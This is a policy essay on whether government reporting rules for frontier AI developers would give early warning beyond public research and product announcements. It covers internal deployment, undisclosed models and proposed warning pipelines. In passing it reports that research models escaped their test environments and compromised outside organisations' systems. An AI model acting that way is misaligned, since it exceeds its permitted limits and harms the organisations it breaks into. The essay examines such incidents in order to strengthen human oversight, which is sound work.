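# Would reporting of AI developments give early warning if most progress is published openly?

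## What early warning means and where news of AI progress appears

Reporting requirements for artificial intelligence are rules that require the companies building the most advanced AI models to tell a government, and sometimes the public, what those models can do, what dangers the companies see in them, and what has gone wrong. California enacted such rules in September 2025, and other governments have adopted or proposed their own. Lawmakers want them for several reasons, including accountability, public trust and warning. In the California act, the legislature says one of its aims is to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the online archive AGORA).

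Reports give early warning if a government that receives them learns of developments requiring action sooner than it would from public sources. AI researchers publish a great deal, and companies announce new models to sell them. If most progress becomes public this way, a government could learn nearly everything in time just by reading. But if important developments stay inside companies for weeks or months, reports could give officials time to act that public sources would not.

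In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues publicly posted a preprint, *Scaling laws for neural language models*, which showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as its makers add computing power, data and parameters. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, cited such results as evidence that officials could form a rough idea of systems before anyone built them.

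According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the American company Anthropic began using an early version of the language model internally on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic published the card on April 7, 42 days after internal use began. It had also given the model to outside testers, including some government organisations, so a few officials may have known of it before the public did, though they would have learned of it from the company rather than from anything published.

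### The main terms

An *early warning* is information that reaches someone who can act on it before a capability or danger has its effect. A paper published two years before anyone can misuse its method may give early warning, but a secret report that arrives the day after an attack gives no early warning of that attack.

*Lead time* is the time between learning of a development and the moment when a response would come too late. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a proposal addressed to the US Congress, Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024) argue that defenders need lead time to coordinate and develop countermeasures. The responses they have in mind include a developer restricting access to its model, agencies and companies using a new capability defensively, and a government tightening export controls. A developer can restrict access within hours, but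 export controls take far longer, so the same warning may come in time for one and too late for the other.

A *frontier developer* is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable general AI models. Legislators need a criterion that is easier to check than "most capable", so California's definition relies on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning.

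*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of *internal deployment*: making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be doing work, such as writing the company's code or helping to design its next model, so a system still under construction does not count.

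An *undisclosed model* is a trained model whose existence or abilities are known only to the company that made it. Such a model may sit unused, and a company may internally use a model it has already announced, so internal deployment and secrecy do not always go together. Some models are partly disclosed. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the company would not release it for months. The public knew that the model existed and what its best result was, but outsiders had no means of finding out what else it could do.

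### Methods, capabilities and dangerous events

An early warning about AI can concern a new method (a way of building or training models), a new capability (something a model can now do) or a dangerous event (a model causing harm, nearly causing it, or acting outside its permitted limits). Outsiders hear about these in different ways.

News of methods comes mostly from the open literature, meaning papers, preprints, technical reports and code that anyone can read. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments could count papers by topic, follow scores on shared tests, and estimate from the papers how much computing power a result took. A sudden rise in published work on AI for hacking, for instance, might lead a government to put more money into cyberdefence. They thought governments could do this monitoring without access to companies' secrets, and noted that the technologies then troubling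 governments, including deepfakes and facial recognition, had been in research and development for well over a decade.

The open literature contains only what researchers choose to publish. When a company keeps a method secret, outsiders may learn of it through a leak or a theft, which are poor sources of warning. AI Frontiers recounts that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, so the thief had this information before any official did.

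News of a model's capabilities usually comes from the released product. Once a company releases a model, users describe what it does, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Kwon and Casper list these signals and observe that internal deployment produces none of them, so information gets out only when the company decides to share it. A release normally comes with a system card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without putting the model on general sale, so a company can make a capability public and still hold the model back. Accidental leaks can also reveal internal models, though no one can count on them. In July 2025 a US government staffer leaked access to at least 52 internal language models belonging to xAI, Elon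 Musk's AI company.

Developers do not always know what their models can do. Kraprayoon and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities can arise unnoticed during development and even after release, and they count independent security researchers among the people likely to find them first. Developers cannot report capabilities they have not noticed, and giving many people access to the model may uncover them sooner.

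Dangerous events are the hardest AI developments to see from outside. Volunteers and researchers collect reports of some harms that happen in public. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described it, but those reports covered tangible harms from systems already in use, not near misses. The public learns what happens in a laboratory's own tests only if the laboratory discloses it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in the journal *Science*, Holz credited the companies for disclosing this but added that nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That may go slightly too far, since the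 owner of a compromised system can notice a break-in, though it is harder to trace the break-in to an AI model and then to a particular experiment.

Whether researchers publish "most progress" depends on what one counts, and the claim could be true of methods but false of dangerous events. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 new methods appear in print. An official who reads all 95 will understand in general where the technology is going. The scaling laws, for example, gave reason to expect that larger models would be better, but no way of telling that one particular model, in the spring of 2026, would be able to break into web browsers unaided.

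### Four kinds of report

Reporting rules and proposals call for different information at different stages of a model's life. The earliest is notice that a developer is training a large model or is about to. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to send the federal government such notices for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kolt and colleagues likewise propose sending details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments, because the details are commercially sensitive. Officials can learn from a training notice who may soon have a very capable model, but not what the model will be able to do, because the developer does not know yet.

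A *capability report* is a developer's account of what a model can do, and it can be public or confidential. System cards are public, and California accepts one in place of the public transparency report it requires when a developer releases a new frontier model. A confidential report goes to a government office before the public hears anything. Kraprayoon and colleagues want this kind, with an office that would pass each report on to whoever can respond. A public report of a new way to attack software informs attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas a confidential one can give defenders a head start. However, a confidential report warns only the people the receiving office decides to tell.

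An *internal-use risk report* is a developer's assessment of the dangers of using its own models inside the company. In California, large frontier developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, according to AGORA's copy of the act. Some companies also publish broader documents that overlap with these assessments. Anthropic separates its system cards, which each cover one new model, from its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from all its models and the safeguards around them.

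An *incident report* is notice that a model has caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside its permitted limits. In California these also go to the Office of Emergency Services and stay out of public records, though from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with the names removed. Kolt and colleagues would also share the information with independent experts and with other developers that file reports of their own. An incident report comes too late to warn of the incident it describes, but it can warn of later ones, which is a good reason to include near misses. Kraprayoon and colleagues similarly argue for capability reports as the way to prevent the worst incidents.

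These four include almost nothing about new methods. A training notice may include some information on training techniques, as it would under the scheme of Kolt and colleagues, but otherwise the reports cover capabilities, risks and events. Reporting rules therefore mostly omit new methods, the part of AI progress that the open literature covers best.

### A way to count what a report adds

A short calculation can keep the separate questions apart. It is an aid to thought and not a result from the literature:

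expected days gained = chance that the development is otherwise unseen × chance that the developer reports it × chance that the recipient acts × days of lead time gained

In an invented example, officials would miss 30 per cent of important developments without a report, developers report 60 per cent of those, the receiving agency acts on half of the reports, and each report acted on gives officials 60 more days than they would otherwise have had. The average gain is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 60 = 5.4 days per important development. If officials would miss 80 per cent and nothing else changed, the average gain would be 14.4 days.

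The terms are multiplied because a warning has to pass through every stage. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) glossary entry *early warning system* similarly divides such a system into knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication, and readiness to respond, and notes that failure in one part could make the whole system fail. Kraprayoon and colleagues saw a weakness of this kind in the American arrangements of 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected developers' reports, but it had neither the mandate nor the resources to coordinate a response, and it shared little with the rest of the government.

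"Unseen" has to mean unseen by the people who would act, which is a wider category than "unpublished". Kolt and colleagues recall that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, at all. A government can miss what is in plain view, and a report addressed to a named office might then help even though it contains no secret. (Or it might join the pile of things the office has not read.)

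The terms also depend on one another. Developers may be least willing to report the developments that outsiders cannot see, so a high figure for "unseen" would come with a low one for "reported". In the example with 80 per cent unseen, the gain falls back to 5.4 days if developers report 22.5 per cent of the hidden developments instead of 60 per cent.

The figure of 5.4 days is an average of a 9 per cent chance of gaining 60 days and a 91 per cent chance of gaining none, and it treats all days and all developments as equal. A software company that needs 90 days to repair a flaw could finish with 60 extra days if it already had 40, but not if it had only 10, though it may have repaired the worst of the damage by then. A rule that gains nothing in nine cases out of ten could still be worth having if the tenth is a model that can attack hospitals or power grids.

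## The case that reporting rules add little warning

A report gives no warning if the officials who receive it already know the news. The main objection to reporting rules is that officials would very rarely miss an important development without them. The chance of missing one was the first term in the calculation of expected days gained. If that chance were only 5 per cent and the other invented figures stayed the same, the average gain would fall from 5.4 days to 0.9.

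The objection runs as follows:

1. Researchers publish their advances, and companies announce theirs.
2. Competitors and independent analysts read the news at once.
3. Anything a company withholds leaks, or another group reinvents it within months.
4. A government that reads well therefore already has the warning.
5. A duty to file reports adds cost for companies and noise for officials, and almost no warning.

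This argument combines points from several sources. The computer scientist Yann LeCun comes closest to making its claims about publication and secrecy, but he is discussing how science advances, not what companies should file. Trade associations complain that reporting is costly and produces uninformative reports. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes many of the mechanisms but doesn't conclude that reporting rules add little warning.

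### Why researchers publish and companies announce

Scientists publish partly because their profession expects it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun tells James Manyika of Google that an unpublished advance is not research, because its inventors may be fooling themselves. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was formerly chief scientist of Meta's AI research group, says he has watched ideas rise through industrial laboratories and come to look amazing when nobody had challenged or checked them. He also says that by 2012 AI researchers routinely posted papers online months before peer review.

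Companies have their own reasons to allow publication. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that published work shows other employers how good a researcher is, and that the most capable young researchers have the most to gain from this. A company that forbids publication will struggle to hire them. LeCun agrees, and adds that managers find it very hard to judge the long-term value of research, so they use outsiders' citations and prizes to decide which of their own teams to take seriously.

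Companies also have to describe their products to sell them, and they sometimes announce models they are not selling. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, attributes the Trump administration's reported interest in vetting new models partly to concern about Anthropic's Mythos. If he is right, a public announcement was enough to alarm the White House. But the announcement came 42 days after Anthropic started using the model internally, so this example is stronger evidence that companies announce their models than that they do so promptly.

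LeCun grants that companies publish less as work gets closer to a product, and that a company wanting to keep its competitive edge will eventually stop publishing. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI and Google were limiting what they shared to keep their advantage, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI 4dae Cheonwang' Yan LeCun*. Bostrom's description of Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu researchers regularly presenting their latest work dates from 2016 and is too old to rely on as an account of frontier developers now.

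### How news spreads and secrets wear out

Published results spread quickly. LeCun recalls that almost every mobile speech recognition system used deep learning within eighteen months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), had about 700 citations before its authors presented it at a conference. According to Bostrom, one reason companies can absorb a rival's work so quickly is that they do original research partly to maintain the skill needed to understand other people's.

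Secrets spread more slowly, partly through people. Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important route for ideas. An engineer who changes jobs without taking any documents still knows which approaches worked, and that can save her new employer months of failed experiments.

Other groups can also work out a secret for themselves, and doing so gets cheaper each year. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then among the most capable open-source language models, had cost less than a million dollars to train, using fewer than 400 graphics chips for two months. They were writing when GPT-4 was the state of the art, and arguing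 against licences to build models, a much heavier measure than reports. They thought licensing would buy a few years at most. That may be too little to justify trying to stop a technology spreading, but it would be a very long delay in receiving a warning, so the objection to reporting holds only if reinvention takes months rather than years.

LeCun doubts that anyone can keep a decisive secret at all. He says that if a group can solve a problem in secret, the problem was probably not very hard, and that the idea that ten people working in secret will produce human-level AI within a few years is "complete BS". Bostrom's paper illustrates the advantage of a larger community with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. Suppose an advanced system requires *k* separate ideas and a group has probability *p* of finding each of them in a given time. Working alone, the group finds them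 all with probability *p*^*k*. With invented figures, a small group that has an even chance of finding each of ten ideas finds all ten with probability 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. A community four times as large misses any one idea with probability 0.5^4, so it finds each with probability 0.94 and all ten with probability 0.52.

The equipment is hard to hide too. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) survey proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. They argue that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. They are replying to several of the writers they review, who think that a country could develop AGI unnoticed far more easily than nuclear weapons, which need a large infrastructure. The reply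 still holds, because a large data centre takes up land and needs a power supply, and its owner must buy chips from somebody. An observer can use these signs to estimate how much computing power a company is about to have, but not to tell whether the company is using it to train a model or to serve customers.

### Cost and noise

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required companies to report every quarter whether they were developing, or planned to develop within six months, a model or computing cluster above set thresholds, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a memo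 by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes a statement that the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments", which suggests that someone in government thought reading published work was not enough.

In public comments, the Software & Information Industry Association, SIIA (2024), warned that such broad questions might produce an "overwhelming volume of data" and so make the information less valuable to the bureau. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, CCIA (2024), predicted that officials would struggle to review so much material so quickly. Both groups wanted reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year.

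All three thought that the bureau had underestimated the work. The bureau had allowed 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The Chamber listed the teams that would have to contribute, from the managers of computing infrastructure to the lawyers. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would spend about 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time employees work, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford that. The cost argument is stronger for smaller developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *AI Model Facts* that transparency mandates can hit small companies hardest. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) raises a similar worry about open-source projects, whose many informal contributors may not know who "owns" a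 model. A high compute threshold would exempt most of these small companies and projects.

The complaint about noise deserves more weight, and some people who want stricter rules share it. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that California's act does not define an adequate assessment of catastrophic risk or require any particular test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a large company could comply by declaring, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. An official could read many such filings and learn very little. Better questions and outside checks might fix this, so the complaint counts more against badly designed reports than against reporting itself.

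None of the three trade groups told the bureau that the information was already public. The Chamber expected the reports to contain "highly sensitive information", CCIA wrote of proprietary information with possible security implications, and both asked for an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. SIIA asked the bureau to clarify whether it would grant one. Some of what they wanted to protect, such as how a company guards its models against theft, would not give officials early warning of anything. But a company cannot easily argue that its plans for the next six months are both a trade secret and already known. The Center for Data Innovation, another critic of the rule, conceded that the data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Its main complaint was that a compute threshold could miss a capable model trained with less computing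 power.

The less frequent schedule would also have made the reports worse at warning. If something unexpected happens at a random moment and the company mentions it in the next regular filing, the average wait is half the interval between filings: about 46 days for quarterly reports and 183 for annual ones. Six months is long enough for a good deal of news to come out by other means. (A filing about plans is different, since it can arrive before training begins.)

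### Reading instead of reporting

A government that accepted the objection would need to hire people to read what is published. Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should monitor AI development, and an office doing this might, for example, have three teams of analysts. One team would sort new papers by subject and pick out those that made something dangerous cheaper or easier. Another would follow scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and would test newly released models itself, because developers choose which of their own scores to advertise. A third would use construction projects, power supplies and chip purchases to estimate how much computing power each company would have in a year. Together they would forecast which capabilities were coming and tell the agencies that would have to respond.

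*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US government unit to do the last part of this job. The unit would forecast capabilities relevant to security, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency.

Public monitoring has some advantages over reports. It covers foreign developers, which may not have to report to the government, and efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. It also does not depend on a company's willingness to describe its own problems. An office that had read everything public would know which few questions to ask companies, which would partly address SIIA's complaint about volume.

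But each source of information has gaps. SIIA itself describes the popular benchmarks as imperfect proxies that developers may game and that are likely to change. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) points out that companies assess the same danger in different ways, so outsiders cannot easily compare results, and that a company may abandon a voluntary commitment to publish when its business incentives change. The US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *AI System Disclosures*, judges that disclosure at a company's discretion is less useful for holding it to account than standard, regular disclosure. Andreessen Horowitz, which generally opposes mandates, accepts that without disclosure laws the public may come to understand closed systems less well than open ones. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, Chaudhry (2024) asked on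 behalf of the Future of Life Institute for a registry to track large concentrations of chips, which would be unnecessary if outsiders could already see them well enough.

Several of these authors would therefore add sources inside the companies. Wasil and colleagues want the government to interview developers' employees regularly and to place auditors in the companies. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends a voluntary channel for reports from individual staff and third parties. These measures would make a government less dependent on official company filings, but they go well beyond reading what is public.

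### Most progress and the progress that matters

Even if researchers publish most progress, they may not publish the progress a government needs to be warned about. Suppose they make 1,000 advances in a year and publish 900, and 20 of the 1,000 call for some response. Those 20 could all be among the published advances or all among the 100 kept secret. The publication rate would guarantee that at least one such advance was public only if there were more than 100 of them.

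Companies do not choose at random what to withhold. If they did, about 18 of the 20 would be public, and the objection would be strong. LeCun says companies publish basic research and keep quiet as they approach an application, and a dangerous capability usually belongs to a working system, which is already at or near application. He also allows that a laboratory might publish less for reasons of safety or geopolitics. A responsible laboratory would then be especially likely to withhold the advances that most worried it.

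Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities, goals and plans is what lets outsiders prepare, and that this does not require detailed technical information. The academic habits behind the objection mostly produce technical information, such as the scaling laws, and a government cannot tell from it what one company's newest model can do.

Another weakness of the claim that secrets soon leak or lose their value is timing. If a rival reinvents a secret method after six months and publishes it, officials learn of it six months late, when at least two companies have it. That is good evidence against trying to keep the method secret for ever, but the publication gives very poor early warning. Leaks are no better, as the 2023 theft from OpenAI showed. Eventual disclosure is enough only if the government's response can wait.

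### The reply from ordinary progress

Defenders of the objection can reply that dangerous systems depend on many ordinary advances, most of them public, and that a government watching them will see roughly what is coming. Deep learning took decades to go from an idea to an industry, as LeCun says. Training costs fall along trends that anyone can follow, and in Bostrom's model a small group is unlikely to find ten ideas alone. A warning from a trend might also come years ahead, whereas a confidential report might give officials only a few weeks' extra notice.

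I find no good answer to this reply where the response is slow and general.

 Training more cyberdefenders or replacing old hospital software takes years, and public trends are reason enough to start.

The reply is weaker where officials need to know what has happened and when. In Bostrom's model, the small group had one chance in a thousand because it had to find all ten ideas alone. If other people have published nine of them, it needs only the tenth, and its chance rises to one in two. Bostrom similarly argues that under open development, when the winner is whoever adds a single final insight to a shared stock of ideas, small groups do much better than if everyone worked in secret. So publishing ordinary advances lets a government see roughly what is coming, but it also makes it easier for somebody to take the last step in private.

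Someone who reads everything published may still draw the wrong conclusion. LeCun had advocated self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, for many years. He expected it to work well with video and was surprised that it succeeded mainly with text. If a leading researcher could misjudge where his own favoured method would work, a government analyst may well do the same. Sotala and Yampolskiy found that experts disagreed so much about when AGI would arrive that they doubted whether expertise helped at all in predicting it.

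A sign clear enough to convince everyone may come late. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to politicians and the public, as the Soviet satellite did for space flight. Full human-level AI might follow soon after, while governments would need much longer to negotiate a treaty.

Wasil and colleagues imagine a company whose previous models made its research two or three times faster and whose new model, still under development, seems to make it ten times faster. Analysts who had followed the earlier models might well have predicted this, but they would not know it had happened. Some of the company's employees do know and are worried about national security, but they have no idea whom in the government to tell.

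## The case that reports would reveal unpublished work

In Wasil and colleagues' example, the employees know something that no reader of published papers could find out. Supporters of reporting rules base their case on situations like this. They say that companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside hears of them, and that companies are least likely to publish the abilities governments most need to prepare for, such as breaking into computers, helping to make biological weapons and speeding up AI research itself.

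Both claims affect the expected number of days gained. The length of internal use limits how many days a report could gain, and selective publication makes officials more likely to miss the news without a report.

### From public monitoring to hidden models

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to rely mainly on public information. They thought a government that also knew where developers were using large amounts of computing power could tell which companies were likely to build very capable systems. They allowed that security monitoring might involve companies privately sharing confidential information about emerging threats. They predicted that without better monitoring, the gap between what companies and governments knew would widen, and that surprised policymakers would write hurried, imprecise laws.

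By 2024 this private sharing had become the main proposal. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, note that developers know far more about their systems than officials do. They propose that developers report any evidence that a model can deceive people, find software flaws or help with biological weapons, along with the results of pre-release safety tests. They leave open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model crosses some threshold of capability or risk, which they admit may be harder to define. This choice matters a great deal for early warning, because a company bound only by a pre-release deadline would never have to report on a model it doesn't release.

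A year later, in an AI Frontiers essay on the hidden frontier, Acharya and Delaney added a commercial motive for withholding models. A company whose model can do the work of engineers and researchers has good reason not to sell it to rivals, because it would speed up their work too. Google, for instance, trained a coding assistant on its proprietary data and kept it for its own engineers. Acharya and Delaney expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, and think companies may never release some important systems.

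The models that companies sell may lack the abilities that matter most for early warning, even though companies need revenue and have kept selling very capable models. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 is a version of its Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in areas including hacking, biology and AI research. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would underestimate Mythos 5 in the areas where a government most needs a warning.

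The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, wrote the paper after two government actions in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme in which the government can test a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, though it has since lifted those controls. The institute notes that both measures applied to models that companies had announced or planned to release. A foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could still have used a better, undisclosed successor. The institute estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. It also cites Safe Superintelligence, a company that has never released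 a model, so outsiders have no product to test.

The institute overstates the problem when it says that undisclosed models are entirely unknown to the government. Its own paper cites press reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. AI Frontiers also notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, already examines some models before release by agreement with their developers. Officials may well hear that a new model exists, but they are much less likely to know what it can do.

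Barnett (2026) makes the most demanding version of the argument in *The Closing Window*, a paper about how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The trained parameters of the largest open-weight models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. So a government that learns of a catastrophically dangerous model only after training has already missed the easiest moment to stop it. Barnett would require companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, because otherwise a company could train and release such a model without officials knowing it existed.

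By this reasoning, a capability report on the finished model would also come too late, so officials would have to infer the danger from reports on earlier, weaker models. Barnett concedes that nobody knows in advance what abilities a model will have or where the point of no return lies. His argument therefore supports early and regular reports, but gives less reason to think officials will recognise the decisive one.

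### How a warning would travel

Kraprayoon and colleagues worked out in 2024 how a report might get from the person who notices a dangerous ability to the people who can act on it. They divide those involved into finders, coordinators and defenders.

Finders are the people who first notice what a model can do. They include the developer's staff and hired testers, government evaluators, and independent security researchers. The proposal would require developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and everyone else could report voluntarily. The government could lower the threshold if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, or raise it if models just above the threshold turned out to be harmless.

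A developer's report would identify the company and the model and indicate how sensitive the information was. It would list every test for dangerous abilities the company had run, both during training and before release, with the results and the names of those involved. It would also describe the company's safeguards and emergency plans, and list the amount of computing power used for training, the chips used and their location.

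The coordinator would be a new office within the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its staff would receive the reports, judge how urgent each one was and decide who should see it. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest a severity scale like the one the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses for software flaws. The office could withhold details that other agencies would not need, such as personal information about the testers.

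Defenders would sit in working groups, one for each type of danger, with members from government, companies and civil society. An agency with the right expertise would lead each group. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, could lead the one on nuclear weapons. Each group would first check that the reported ability was real, then plan and carry out a response. If hundreds or thousands of people might die, the matter would go to the president and the National Security Council.

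Suppose a company's testers find that a model still in training can break into a popular web browser. They report it the next day. The coordinator passes the report to the cybersecurity group, which reproduces the result and gives the browser's maker the details on day 8. The maker has a fix ready on day 30, and the company holds the model back until most users have installed it. If the company had said nothing until it announced the model on day 42, the maker would have started work 34 days later than it did, and attackers would also have known by then that such flaws could be found.

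The company could have telephoned the browser's maker itself. Some companies already do something similar, such as OpenAI, whose Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives selected defenders a model before the general public gets it. An AI Frontiers essay calls the period before release a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to find and repair flaws, and accepts that companies could arrange this without government involvement. The office would add most where hundreds of organisations had to act, where the developer did not know which ones they were, or where the developer would have preferred to tell nobody.

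Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that the coordinating office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Staff costs would take up $6 million of this, and computer systems most of the rest. They expect most of the early reports to come from 5 to 10 companies.

At the upper end, each staff member would handle about 67 reports a year, or one every three to four working days. That is enough time to read a report, ask a few questions and send it to the right people, but hardly enough to check a difficult claim about biology. The working groups would have to do that checking, so the whole system would cost more than the $8 million, which covers only the office's own sorting and compliance work.

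The design also dates from June 2024, when the three authors thought that existing models gave no immediate cause for concern. They wanted a small office that could act as a fire alarm and grow later. In 2026, Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview found the sort of ability they had wanted the alarm to warn about.

### Could officials understand the reports, and keep them safe?

One objection to any such office is that its staff would not understand the reports they received. Kolt and colleagues say that a recipient needs technical competence, good security, the legal power to respond and enough independence to do so impartially, and that governments will have to build this combination. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so it is hard to turn a score into a level of risk.

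How much this matters depends on what the report contains. An official may not know what to do on reading that a model's score on a hacking benchmark rose from 61 to 74 per cent. But if the report says that the model broke into a fully updated browser in four attempts out of ten, the official needs to know only who maintains the browser, because the company's testers have already done the difficult technical work. Kolt and colleagues also propose sending reports on hacking to cybersecurity agencies and reports on biology to biosecurity agencies, with outside experts to advise them.

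A government would need to pay for more expertise to handle the harder reports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. That sum is more than ten times the budget of the office that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed, though CAISI would do much more than sort reports.

Another objection is that an office holding companies' secrets would attract spies. Kolt and colleagues would have developers give the government descriptions of a model's architecture, data and training techniques, and would rely on the recipients to protect them. To limit the damage from a theft, they would let developers send especially dangerous information to only some agencies. Kraprayoon and colleagues would instead leave all technical recipes out of the reports, because a thief could use them to build a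 competing system.

Reports would serve early warning better if they left out training methods. The browser's maker does not need to know how the company trained its model, so defenders would lose almost nothing. A thief who obtained a report would still learn which company had the most dangerous model and where it had trained it, and could use any list of unrepaired software flaws to mount attacks. But the model would stay on the company's computers, where spies can already try to steal it. According to AI Frontiers, Google has described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The fifth level is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers.

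### Three ways to cover undisclosed models

Kraprayoon and colleagues designed a system that would cover tests during training, so it could apply to a model before its release. The America First Policy Institute focuses more specifically on undisclosed models and offers three ways the government could learn about them.

The simplest option is to extend the voluntary testing scheme. Executive Order 14409 already mentions deciding whether models "under development" fall within the scheme, but it is unclear whether this gives the government access to them, or when. The agencies in charge could say that it does, and that access should begin as soon as a model equals or beats the company's best existing model on a classified set of hacking tests. Officials would then have their own results and would not need to trust the company's, but only for companies that agreed to take part, and at first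 only for hacking.

Alternatively, the president could require the leading companies to submit such models to agencies including the National Security Agency and the Treasury. Officials would learn the same things without needing each company's consent, and the agencies could use the models to find weaknesses in government networks. Handing over copies would renew the worry about theft, because spies would have more places to steal the models from. Agencies would add much less risk if they tested the models on the companies' own computers. The institute calls hacking abilities at the level of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for national security agencies, so some recipients would probably want to use the models as well as warn others about them.

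The third option is a regular report, perhaps monthly and either voluntary or compulsory. A company would give the test scores of its best undisclosed model, the computing power it used to run such models, and any weaknesses in the models or the systems around them. Officials would see how fast the undisclosed models were improving and how heavily the company relied on them, but could not discover an ability that the company's own tests had missed. The institute accepts that this option favours awareness over practical defence.

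Monthly reporting might be just about fast enough. If undisclosed models are about 60 days ahead of public ones, waiting for the next monthly report would leave about 45 of those days on average, compared with only two weeks for quarterly reports.

For all three options, the institute wants to require a report on any system, at any stage of development, that equals or exceeds the company's best on the classified tests. A company could not avoid reporting by altering the model slightly or by saying that it did not plan to release that version. Read literally, though, the rule would also cover every update that raised a score by a fraction of a point, and officials would soon have the flood of data that SIIA warned about. Requiring a minimum improvement would reduce the number of reports, but a company could then make several changes that each fell just below the minimum.

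The government may already have gone further than any of these options. In August 2026, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* reported that the new federal framework seemed to restrict a company's own staff from using a frontier model while officials evaluated it. Outsiders could not confirm this because the government had not published the rules.

### AI research that needs neither a paper nor a product

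AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new ones, is the hardest case for the view that public sources are enough. That view assumes that researchers want to publish and companies want to sell. But a developer can use a model internally to write training code, run experiments and help build the next model, without publishing or selling anything. The first outward sign might be a successor much better than anyone had expected, after the automation had been under way for months.

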